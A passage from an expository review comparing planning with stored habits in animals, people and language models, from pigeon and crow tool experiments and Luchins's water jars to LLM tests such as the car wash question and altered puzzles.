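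Akam and colleagues could tell this agent from the planner by fitting both models to the choices, but they simulated ten sessions of 10,000 trials per agent. Experiments usually have far less data, and people and animals may mix strategies or use one that matches neither model exactly.

Such habits need not explain most of the human results. The usual participant completes about 200 trials and has been told how the task works, which encourages planning and leaves little time to discover the rules by trial and error. The risk is greater for animals, which train for much longer, and may also apply to highly practiced people. In an earlier experiment that Akam and colleagues discuss, a demanding second task no longer disrupted people's apparently model-based choices after extended training. One possible reason is that they had replaced planning with a rule for each situation, as a commuter who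 once compared several routes may settle on one for rush hour and another for quiet times.

Akam and colleagues suggest limiting training, although this also limits the data. They also suggest using recordings of brain activity to distinguish strategies that can't be told apart by behavior. Finally, they propose occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to *b* and B to *a*. A win in *a* then no longer means that A is the right choice, while a planner only has to update its action model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* later introduced such a task for this reason.

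Reversals make the habit harder to learn, but they do not rule it out. Either state can offer more reward, and either can be the one that action A usually leads to, so there are four possible situations. An agent that could recognize each of them would need only four stored responses. Akam and colleagues accept that a fixed rule could still work, but it would have to combine information about where rewards have come with information about where actions have led.

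### Replanning tests for language models

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) turned the tests of changed rewards and routes into written puzzles for eight language models. In one puzzle, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to $50 in room 6. The model is then told that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, and has to choose which room to enter from the lobby.

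GPT-4, the leading model of the time, averaged 0.67 out of 1 after reward changes and 0.60 after route changes, a small gap given how much the scores varied. It averaged only 0.21 on policy revaluation. A cached map might explain that low score but not the 0.60 after route changes, where such a map should also have done badly. The comparison with people is also loose, because they had to remember the sequences, while a language model has every link in its prompt.

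In the simpler puzzles, the prompt also gives each complete route, so a model can copy one and change a step. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that the successes came from memorizing such routes. On denser networks, where the prompt gave only single links, models could list the links correctly when asked but invented connections or went round in loops. GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts at one shortest-path problem. Those failures are weak evidence about current models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved most of the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set.

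More recent tests let the model discover the route as it moves. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses grids in which the obvious direction is blocked, so the model has to commit to a detour. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the model sees only the four neighboring squares, but its prompt includes a map of what it has found so far. The researchers calculate the value of each move by treating unseen squares as open, so each obstacle the model finds can change the best route. The title refers to agents that represent how good a move is but do not use this to choose. If such an agent made a wrong move after a route change, the error would not show that it lacked the information.

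How a model is trained may affect what it stores. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small and old language model, to predict movements on grids. The version trained on random walks developed something like a map, in which positions no longer depended on the list of past moves. Versions trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on that list, so practice at reaching goals efficiently produced less map-like knowledge.

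Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing a cached map against step-by-step composition. They gave 11 open-weight models two facts, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and asked about a relationship the text didn't state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) usually answered correctly, even with random three-letter strings in place of names.

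The model could answer correctly either by working out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, as with a cached map, or by combining the two facts when asked. To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues copied the model's internal activity for Carol from a second text, in which Alice's *mother* was Beth, into its processing of the first. If that activity stored Carol's relation to Alice, the model should now answer as if it had read the second text. Its answers mostly still matched the first text, which suggests that it had stored the links separately and combined them when asked. In some cases, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards the second text, so the models may store some combined relations as well.

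The task involved no actions or goals, so it tested only one part of planning. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Qin and colleagues point out that when a model writes reasoning tokens, it can revise its map as it goes, which makes it hard to separate building the map from using it.

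## Pigeons, crows and ravens that combine known actions

An agent that combines actions it has only performed separately can't be repeating a stored plan for the whole task. The best-known examples are the chimpanzees that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied on Tenerife from 1913. When he hung fruit too high for them to reach, some stacked boxes and climbed up. A photograph in his book *The Mentality of Apes* (1925) shows a chimpanzee called Grande with a stack four boxes high.

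Köhler attributed such solutions to insight, largely because of how they unfolded. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) recounts a simpler task, in which Köhler hung a banana in one corner of a room and left a wooden crate about 2.5 meters away. All six chimpanzees in the room jumped for the banana and missed. One then paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a meter of the right spot, jumped from it and tore the banana down. The pause, the sudden start and the smooth performance suggested to Köhler that the chimpanzee hadn't found the solution by trial and error.

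But an animal can also recall a solution suddenly and carry it out smoothly, and nobody had watched these apes all their lives. To find out what earlier experience contributes, Epstein and colleagues studied pigeons, which don't normally push things towards targets or climb on one thing to reach another.

### Pigeons with a box and a toy banana

Four pigeons got the full training, with grain as the reward:

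1. Pushing. Each bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the experimenters put at random places along the foot of the wall. The banana was never there, and pushing earned nothing when the spot was missing.
2. Climbing and pecking. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed the box in place under a hanging toy banana, and the bird learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana.
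3. Giving up on jumping. The experimenters left the bird alone with the banana until it no longer flew or jumped at it.

The birds therefore learned two things separately, not three, because they learned climbing and pecking together. In the test, the banana hung 41 centimeters above the floor, the box stood somewhere else, and there was no green spot.

The first three birds behaved very similarly. Each stretched and turned beneath the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, the bird began pushing the box towards the banana, keeping the banana in sight and correcting its course. It stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. The fourth bird took 24 minutes, but bright filming lights had disturbed it, and it solved the problem within four minutes after the experimenters dimmed them.

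Seven other birds had different training:

| Training | Birds | Behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pecking the banana, but not climbing | 2 | Stretched towards the banana, then gave up |
| Climbing and pecking, but not pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed the box around aimlessly; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
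| Full training, except that jumping had not been discouraged | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 |

Epstein and colleagues explain the successes without assuming that any bird foresaw the result. The apparent puzzlement at the start was probably competition between two trained responses, one to the banana and one to the box. Jumping at the banana was no longer rewarded, so that response faded and the bird turned to the box. It was then in nearly the same position as when it had learned to push. Once the box stood under the banana, the bird saw the arrangement in which it had learned to climb and peck. They call this last step automatic chaining, because each action produces the cue for the next.

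Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the account doesn't fully explain why the birds pushed the box *towards the banana*. They suggest that pecking the banana for grain had made it important, as the green spot had been. In support, they report that birds trained to push the box but not to peck the banana didn't push towards the banana until they had also learned to peck it. A bird that inferred its plan would behave the same way, since it would have no reason to want the box under the banana until it knew that pecking the banana produced grain.

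Even with this gap, the experiment weakens Köhler's argument. The pigeons showed the pause, the sudden start and the smooth finish, and retrieved responses could have produced all three. But the experiment doesn't show that Köhler's apes solved the problem in the same way.

Epstein (1985), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, divided the task further by teaching a pigeon climbing and pecking separately. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, added opening a door. The bird quickly combined all four behaviors when the banana hung out of reach and the box stood behind the door. Cook and Fowler (2014) gave pigeons a version of the same problem and found no means-end processing.

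A useful control for the four-part task would leave the box outside and the door shut. A pigeon that opens doors because the sight of one prompts it to would still open this door, but a pigeon that opens the door to get the box would not.

### Crows that use one tool to get another

Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, ran a control much like this one with a species known for making and using tools. They put meat in a hole 15 centimeters deep, too deep for the 5-centimeter stick that lay in the open. An 18-centimeter stick could reach the meat, but it was behind the bars of a box 1.75 meters from the hole. A second box held a stone. To get the meat, the crow had to pull out the long stick with the short one and carry the long stick to the hole.

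Four of the seven crows got the meat on the first trial, three of them without a mistake. The others first succeeded on their 5th, 19th and 23rd trials. Six of the seven first used the short stick to reach for the long one, and all seven probed the box holding the long stick before the box holding the stone, so they weren't probing at random. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the crows reasoned by analogy that since a stick can fetch food that is out of reach, it can also fetch another stick.

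The crows' training makes this step smaller than it looks. Each crow had already done each of three things ten times: get meat from the hole with a long stick, pull a long stick out of one of the boxes by its projecting end and use it to get the meat, and try the short stick in the hole without success. By the time of the test, the long stick was worth having, and these crows already used sticks to reach things they wanted. The stone had little appeal because it had never led to meat.

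Taylor and colleagues then swapped the sticks, so that the long one lay in the open and the crow did not need the boxes. All six crows tested still began by putting the long stick into the box that held the short one. They usually did so only for a moment, and none took the short stick to the hole. Taylor and colleagues attribute the mistake to habit, since probing the box had worked in the previous ten trials, and treat the quick correction as evidence that the crows understood the task. Both explanations may be right, but the mistake suggests that after ten successes the crows were partly retrieving the sequence, much as a language model sometimes collected a key when there was no door to open.

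Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, point out that several mechanisms could produce such sequences. One is the chaining that Epstein proposed for pigeons. A crow that can see every part of the problem may simply respond to one part after another.

Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, therefore hid the parts of the problem from one another, using a wooden screen with compartments on different sides so that a crow could see into only one at a time. In the stick version, one compartment held a stone in a tube, another held a long stick in a tube, and a third held meat on a platform that collapsed when a stone fell on it. The crow looked around for a minute and then received a short stick. It had to use the short stick to get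 the stone, ignoring the long stick, and then drop the stone onto the platform. In the stone version, the crow used a stone to release a stick, then used the stick to get meat from a tube.

To pass, a crow had to solve 16 trials out of 20, usually within 40 trials. Of the 11 crows that began with the stick version, 8 passed, 4 of them with at most 5 errors. Only 4 of the 11 then passed the stone version. Three other crows began with the stone version and failed it, but then passed the stick version. For the eight crows tested in the second year, a trial also ended if the bird carried a tool to a compartment and only looked in, so these crows had to choose from memory.

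This is a much better test than one with every part in view. Both hidden objects were working tools, and they changed places at random, so a crow couldn't succeed by preferring tools to other objects or one compartment to another. But in the stick version the right object was always the stone, so a crow might have learned over the trials to take its stick to wherever it had seen the stone.

The second experiment made such a rule harder to use by mixing the two versions with "shortcut" trials, in which the crow started with a stone and the meat was already on the platform. The crow should then have gone straight to the meat and ignored the two sticks on offer. Four of the eight crows passed, after 25, 26, 39 and 69 trials. They had learned to leave out a step when it served no purpose, but three stored responses would be enough to produce this behavior. A crow with a stick would go to the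 stone, and a crow with a stone would go to the stick if another stone was on offer and otherwise to the meat. A crow could have learned these rules in 25 trials, particularly as it already knew two of the three kinds of trial.

In the third experiment, both compartments held the same kind of object, but the crow's starting tool worked on only one of the two apparatuses. Three crows scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 when they started with a stick. When they started with a stone, none passed within 20 trials and only one passed within 60. The high scores with the stick are evidence of flexibility, because the crows had never had to choose between apparatuses in this way, although earlier training had taught them that sticks work in tubes. Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead. That claim is too strong, because they judged success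 over blocks of rewarded trials, which gave the crows time to learn.

A crow may also combine actions correctly but know too little about what those actions require. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, describes crows that learned to trigger a platform by pushing it with their beaks and later dropped objects onto it. They were no more likely to choose heavy objects than objects too light to work. They seem to have learned that something must touch the platform, but not that it must hit hard enough. An agent with this incomplete action model would make the same mistake even if its inference were perfect.

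### Ravens choosing a tool for later

If an animal has to choose a tool long before it can use it, nothing in view prompts the final step. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested this with five hand-raised ravens, four in each of two tasks. In the first, the ravens learned in a few trials that a certain stone opened an apparatus containing food, and found that other objects did not. The next day, the experimenters showed each bird the apparatus when the bird had no stone, then took it away. An hour later, in another place, they offered the bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They returned the apparatus 15 minutes after the bird chose. In the second task, the birds practiced swapping a token for food 35 times, then had to choose the token before the experimenter who traded with them returned.

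The ravens chose the stone in 50 of 56 trials and the token in 143 of 144 choices. All eight first choices were correct, and in six of those trials the bird later used what it had chosen. The birds also did well when they had to wait 17 hours. When the tray included a small piece of food, they still chose the stone or token almost three-quarters of the time, and they chose it every time when they could use it immediately.

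Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the ravens' correct first choices can't have come from habit. They also argue that if the ravens had simply valued the stone and token for their own sake, the length of the wait would have made no difference. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) replies that the study doesn't demonstrate planning and calls for experiments that explicitly test other explanations.

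Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, provides such an explanation in the form of a simulation. The simulated animals never consider the future. They store a value *v* for each action in each situation, and a value *w* for each situation or object. When an animal takes action *B* in situation *S* and ends up in situation *S′*, both values move towards what *S′* is worth:

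Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here *u* is an inborn value, such as that of food, and α is the learning rate. Value spreads backwards from the food. The apparatus gains value because it leads to food, and then taking the stone gains value because it leads to the apparatus. These are cached values. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), so an animal usually but not always chooses the action with the highest value.

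A simplified calculation with Lind's settings shows how such an animal can choose correctly the first time. Food is worth 6, every action starts at 1, α is 0.2 and β is 1. (The calculation leaves out the small cost of acting and the option of doing nothing.) After 8 rewarded practice trials, taking the stone is worth about 3.1. After 35, taking the token is worth about 6.0. Five unrewarded attempts reduce the value of taking a useless object to about 0.33. If the animal then has to choose between the right object and three useless ones, the probabilities are:

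- Stone: e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + 3e^0.33), or about 85 percent.
- Token: e^6.0 / (e^6.0 + 3e^0.33), or about 99 percent.

The real ravens chose the stone 89 percent of the time and the token 99 percent of the time. First-trial success is therefore weak evidence of planning when the animal has already practiced with the right object and learned that the others are useless.

Lind put 500 simulated animals through the whole procedure. Their performance, like the ravens', dropped when the tray included a small piece of food and was almost perfect when they could use their choice immediately. In the model, the wait matters because the bird gets nothing when it first picks up the stone and is rewarded only when it handles the stone again later, whereas every choice is rewarded at once if there is no wait. The ravens also did the no-wait experiment last, after they had received many more rewards.

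The simulated animals chose the stone less often than the ravens did, which Lind attributes partly to the birds' rich experience with objects and people. The model's predictions were least accurate for a control in an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos, in which the apes got food for bringing a tool back but didn't have to use it. The apes brought the right tool only 2 times out of 16, fewer than the model predicted. When the model left out the values for objects and situations, the simulated animals increasingly took the small piece of food, so the raven results do rule out the simplest kind of stimulus-response learning.

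Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended their conclusion in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. In their definition, as Lind quotes it, flexible planning means making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently perceive, in domains for which one isn't predisposed. Lind points out that the model meets this definition even though it can't simulate outcomes. So the two sides partly disagree about what to call planning. The ravens may well have worked out that they would need the stone, but they would have made much the same choices if they had only learned that it was valuable.

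Researchers from both sides of the debate then designed and preregistered a stricter test. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform, and a hook with a food dispenser, so all three tools had earned food. Using only the tube, they also taught the crows that they would see an apparatus, choose an item from a tray 5 minutes later, and get access to the apparatus 10 minutes after that. In the test, the crows saw the platform or the dispenser instead, and the tray held all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple.

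If the crows had relied on stored value alone, they should have chosen the stick, which had earned the most in the preceding trials. Three of the four instead chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen, in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, against 2 expected by chance. The fourth did so in 3. Only four of the nine crows that began training reached the test, so the result shows that some crows can do this but not that it is typical.

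This is strong evidence against Lind's model in its original form, but a somewhat richer kind of retrieval could still explain the result. The crows had learned which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering the platform may have been enough to prompt them to take the stone. Boeckle and colleagues consider an associative explanation unlikely but don't rule it out.

### What a recombination test needs

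Success counts against retrieval only if the experimenter knows what the animal has learned before and the animal has never combined the parts. The animal must also succeed on the first trial, because one reward can start turning a new combination into a stored plan. The test should include lures that resemble the right tool and have been just as useful in the past. Boeckle and colleagues describe an experiment in which children under five remembered which problem they had seen, but chose at random between two objects that both had high value. If the other object had been useless, the same children might have appeared to plan.

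| Study | Known history | Parts never joined before | First-trial success | Good lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, pigeons | Yes, for the relevant skills | Yes, though climbing and pecking came as a pair | Yes | None |
| Taylor and colleagues, crows | Partly; caught in the wild | Only using one stick to get another was new | Four of seven | Weak: a stone |
| Gruber and colleagues, crows | Partly; caught in the wild | Yes, though the crows had used each tool for food | Not the measure used | Yes |
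| Kabadayi and Osvath, ravens | Partly; hand-raised, with varied experience | No; mainly the wait was new | All eight first choices correct | No; known to be useless |
| Boeckle and colleagues, crows | Partly; caught in the wild | Yes; tool use and the order of events taught separately | Scored over ten trials, with no sign of learning | Yes |

None of the studies meets all four conditions. Pigeons raised and trained in a laboratory come closest to having a known history, whereas researchers rarely know everything a language model was trained on.

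Even a study that met all four would not rule out chaining, in which the result of each action prompts the next. To test for chaining, an experimenter has to remove the reason for a step while leaving its cue in place, as in Gruber's shortcut trials. For their own task, Boeckle and colleagues propose visibly removing or destroying the platform after the crow has seen it. A crow that chooses the stone because it remembers the platform would probably still take the stone, while one that chooses the stone for what the stone will do should now take the apple.

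## Familiar methods that no longer work, from water jars to the car wash question

In the control Boeckle and colleagues proposed, a crow that took the stone after seeing the platform destroyed would be relying on a method that could no longer work. People make this kind of mistake too, and experimenters can easily produce it by letting a method succeed several times, then setting a problem that looks the same but in which the method fails. An agent that works out its plan should notice that a precondition is missing, or that the usual steps don't lead to the goal, and look for another method.

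### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published a large set of such experiments in 1942. Each person had three unmarked jars of known size and unlimited water, and had to measure out an exact amount. Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016), in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*, reprint the classic series of ten problems, which includes these three:

| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | Shorter solution |
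|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 7 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 8 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

In problem 1, the solver fills jar B, then pours from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The first five problems all need this formula. Problems 6 and 7 can be solved with either the formula or a much shorter solution. In problem 8, the formula gives the wrong amount and only the short solution works. Both work again in problems 9 and 10.

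Most people kept using the formula for as long as it worked. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports that in one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77 percent of solutions to the first two problems with a shortcut used the long formula. Shulman also explains that this is weak evidence that people had stopped thinking, because someone who has practiced the formula can apply it in a few seconds and would probably lose time by looking for a shortcut. Keeping it may be sensible, just as the hotel guest has little reason to read the notice in her fiftieth room.

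Problem 8 is a better test, because there the formula gives a wrong answer. Luchins thought that one practice problem had as much effect as many. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found otherwise when they gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems:

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems that allowed it | Solved the problem where the formula fails |
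|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The percentages imply groups of only 9 to 21 students, so each figure is rough, but both downward trends were statistically significant. A single practice problem was enough to keep most students from using the short method, but it took far more practice to keep them from solving the problem where the formula fails. Crooks and McNeil assigned students to the groups at random, so those with 40 practice problems could presumably subtract 3 from 28 as well as the others, but more than half of the 40-problem group didn't find that solution.

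Some students also went back to the formula after it had failed. On the next two problems, where both methods worked again, 37 of the 81 students did not use the short method both times. According to research described in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, even people deliberately looking for another solution tend to start with the wrong jar.

Sovansky and Ohlsson wrote a simple program that shows how an agent capable of means-end inference can still behave like this. The program first tries the last solution that worked, provided it can remember all the steps. If that fails, it usually compares the current amount with the goal and adds or subtracts the jar that brings it closest. On problem 8 the stored formula gives the wrong amount, 42, so the program uses this comparison to start with 28 and subtract 3. A version that could remember five steps used the long formula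 90 percent of the time on problems 6 and 7. A version that could remember only three steps couldn't store the four-step formula, so it always found the shortcut.

Among their 67 students, those with larger working memories also tended to use the short method less often, though the trend was weak (r = −0.28). But the program solved problem 8 in every run, while only 68 percent of the students with the smallest working memories and 59 percent of those with the largest solved it. The students who failed either never began a fresh search or gave up before it succeeded.

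*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked for a similar effect in three language models, including GPT-4o, by putting worked examples in the prompt before a mathematics problem. The examples made the models more accurate but did not change how many steps they took. The paper concludes that the models have a mental set, because they need several steps for problems that people solve in one. This differs from Luchins's finding that practice with a long method keeps people from noticing a short one.

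### The car wash question

Language models may acquire such habits in training. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The user also told them that the purpose of the trip was to wash the user's car. All four recommended walking, and the question spread widely.

In the planning notation, washing the car at the car wash has two relevant preconditions: the customer must be there, and so must the car. Driving satisfies both, but walking leaves the second, hidden one unsatisfied. Walking is better advice for most errands 50 meters away, so recommending it for short distances would usually work. That policy fails here because it ignores the purpose of the trip.

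Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models. On a single try, 11 of 53 models correctly chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five chose driving every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave both answers.

Some right answers had nothing to do with the precondition. On its first try, Perplexity's model Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

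### Changing the distance and the goal separately

A single answer doesn't reveal which part of the question produced it. In March 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, reported an experiment that changed the parts one at a time. They began with six open-weight models and a car wash 100 meters away, and calculated a score for each version of the question:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

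The two probabilities are those the model gives to "walk" and "drive" as its final answer. A positive score means that "walk" is more likely. One of the six models, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 2.2, which makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive". All six models gave "walk" the higher probability in each of six phrasings.

The researchers then changed either the distance or the goal and measured how far the score moved. Suppose a model's score starts at 6. Moving the car wash far away brings it to −14, a change of 20, while replacing the goal with another errand brings it to 7, a change of 1. The distance then has 20 times as much influence as the goal. For someone who has noticed the precondition, the ratio should be close to zero, because she would drive to the car wash whatever the distance but walk to get a coffee 100 meters away.

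For the six models, the ratio was between 8.7 and 38 with the most drastic changes, in which 100 meters became 100 kilometers and getting a car washed became buying a coffee. When Li and colleagues used vaguer replacements ("not far from my home" and "take care of something"), the ratio for the same models ranged from 1.2 to about 19. In a revised version of the paper, they treat the ratio only as a rough ranking, with distance ahead of the goal. They also added a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving in all six phrasings. Its ratio with the vaguer replacements was 0.5, so the goal mattered more than the distance.

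Another test avoids comparing two unlike changes by varying distance for both errands, washing the car and getting a coffee. Li and colleagues used distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For some of the models, the table gives the shortest distance at which each preferred driving.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
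| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

Every model in the table switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for coffee, so none of them ignored the goal. Most still treated it as one reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. But the car has to be there to be washed, and even a distance of 10 meters can't outweigh that precondition.

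Li and colleagues calculated these scores without letting the models write any reasoning, so they measure an initial preference rather than what a model would conclude after reasoning. The scores may also partly reflect a bias towards one of the two words, since GPT-OSS-20B apparently favored walking 100 kilometers for a coffee. Results can also change with the wording and set-up. GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in all of Li's phrasings but was right only once in ten tries in Opper's test.

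### Other hidden preconditions

To find out whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues asked 14 models 500 questions, ten times each. In most of the questions, an option that is close, quick or cheap, or that simply sounds right, fails because of something the question doesn't mention. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 74.6 percent of the questions correctly all ten times, and Qwen3-32B did worst, at 49.6 percent.

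These totals also include questions without a hidden precondition. On the 142 basic questions that had one, the models gave the right answer 84 percent of the time on average, but their success depended on what was missing:

| Hidden precondition | A means that fails | Average right |
|---|---|---|
| The object must be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 62% |
| The means must be capable of the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91% |
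| The means must be in working order | Driving with a flat tire | 93% |
| The place must offer the service | Going to a gas station for new tires | 84% |
| The timing or order must be right | Going to a store that has closed | 82% |

The benchmark also has 141 rewritten questions in which the precondition no longer applies. In one, the customer only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. Twelve of the 14 models passed fewer of these than of the originals. A model that answers "drive" to both versions may just associate car washes with driving.

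The grading probably exaggerated this effect. A language model graded the answers, and it was told which precondition each question was about. In a later check, Li and colleagues gave similar information to another grader, which marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the precondition no longer applied. The rewrites also changed much more than the precondition.

They therefore built a stricter set of 100 pairs called CORE-100. The two questions in a pair differ by a small edit that removes the precondition and reverses the right answer, and at least four of five human raters had to agree on each answer. The models chose between two fixed options, so their answers needed no grader. Li and colleagues measured what they call selectivity:

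selectivity = P(demanding option when needed) − P(demanding option when not needed)

The demanding option is the one that satisfies the precondition, such as taking the car. A model that always chooses it or never chooses it scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

Ten models took this test, in versions available in July 2026. When an object had to be at the destination, they chose the demanding option 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent for the other kinds of precondition. When the precondition no longer applied, they still chose that option 19 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the kind of precondition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average.

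Reminders did little to help the models, which suggests that they weren't simply forgetting to check preconditions. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable gain, a small rise of 0.04 in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was asked to break the goal into parts. Another prompt asked the models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the demanding option unnecessarily 31 percentage points more often, and it was no better at identifying when that option was needed.

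Companies have released stronger models since July, so these rates may already be out of date. Newer models may also have learned the answer to the car wash question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the question's popularity may have inflated some of their results. A model that answers "drive" today could be retrieving the corrected answer, so pairs of questions are a better test than the original.

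### How people do

People also get the question wrong. At Opper's request, the company Rapidata asked 10,000 people to answer it by pressing one of two buttons, and 71.5 percent chose driving, the correct answer. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right answers out of ten.

This is by far the largest human sample for this question, but it is unclear what the result means. Wunderlich says that the participants had no time to think, and unlike the models, they did not have to give a reason. A score of 71.5 percent could mean that everyone read the question and the short distance misled 28.5 percent of them. It could also mean that 57 percent pressed a button at random, half of them correctly by luck, and everyone else got it right. The human raters for CORE-100 were much more consistent, but Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters agreed, so their agreement isn't a fair baseline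 either.

The question is also slightly odd, because people don't usually ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible. A helpful listener might therefore assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the speaker wants to check the prices first. Walking is good advice on either reading, and an agent could reach that answer by inference.

Li and colleagues' work gives this objection some support. The car wash scenario itself failed their validation with human raters, failed again after the one rewrite their rules allowed, and was left out of CORE-100. They record no other reason for excluding it. The raters may have disagreed about the original question, or the problem may have been with the version without the precondition.

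Ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the models' errors, though. The reasons they gave for walking were nearly always the short distance, saving fuel and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, advising the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through, which makes sense only if the car is already there.

### Altered puzzles and changed premises

A well-known riddle can serve the same purpose as Luchins's practice problems. In the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer needs seven crossings to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the boat is changed to have room for all three, one crossing is enough. An agent that still recites the seven crossings has recognized the puzzle but has not used the new information about the boat.

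Malek and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made many well-known puzzles trivial in this way. Leading models of the time did well on the originals but often failed the easier versions, making errors that came from the original solutions. The same models could solve problems that required the same logic when the description did not resemble the famous puzzle, so the logic was not too hard for them.

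An earlier set of tests changed the premises of ordinary tasks instead. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked language models to do tasks such as adding numbers in base 9 or judging chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. In base 9, 25 + 37 is 63, and an agent that answers 62 has added in base 10. The models, including GPT-4, did much worse on these tasks than on the usual versions, though they still had some success. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check whether the models had understood the new premise.

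A lower score after such a change is weaker evidence of retrieval than a return to the old answer. Most people who understand base 9 would also be slower and make more slips than in base 10, because they have practiced the individual steps far less. The wrong answers are therefore worth examining one by one, since 62 suggests base-10 addition, while 64 is probably a slip in applying the right method.

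### Added constraints and tasks with no solution

Planning tasks allow more exact changes. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one sentence to tasks such as stacking blocks. The added sentence changes which plans work, unlike a test that only renames the blocks and actions. In their example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to swap the red and blue blocks. The usual plan is to put the red block on the table and then the blue block on the red one.

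| Added sentence, in short | Consequence for the usual plan |
|---|---|
| All three blocks start on the table | The first move is unnecessary |
| All three blocks should end up on the table | The second move is wrong |
| After moving red, move yellow immediately | The plan needs a move of the yellow block in between |
| No stack may ever be more than one block high | No plan exists |

Huang and colleagues tested four reasoning models, both on planning directly and on translating the task into a formal language for a separate program to solve. Adding one sentence that stated a constraint roughly halved their performance. This drop would be consistent with retrieving the standard plan and overlooking the constraint. But a constraint can also make the task harder for an agent that infers, because the agent has more to keep track of and may need a longer plan. To separate these explanations,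 an experimenter would count how often the failed plans were the standard ones, and compare each constrained task with an ordinary task that needs an equally long plan.

The task in the last row of the table is unsolvable, and no search is needed to see why. The goal is itself a stack of two blocks, so reaching it would break the rule. An agent that returns the usual two moves has failed to reject a method that no longer works.

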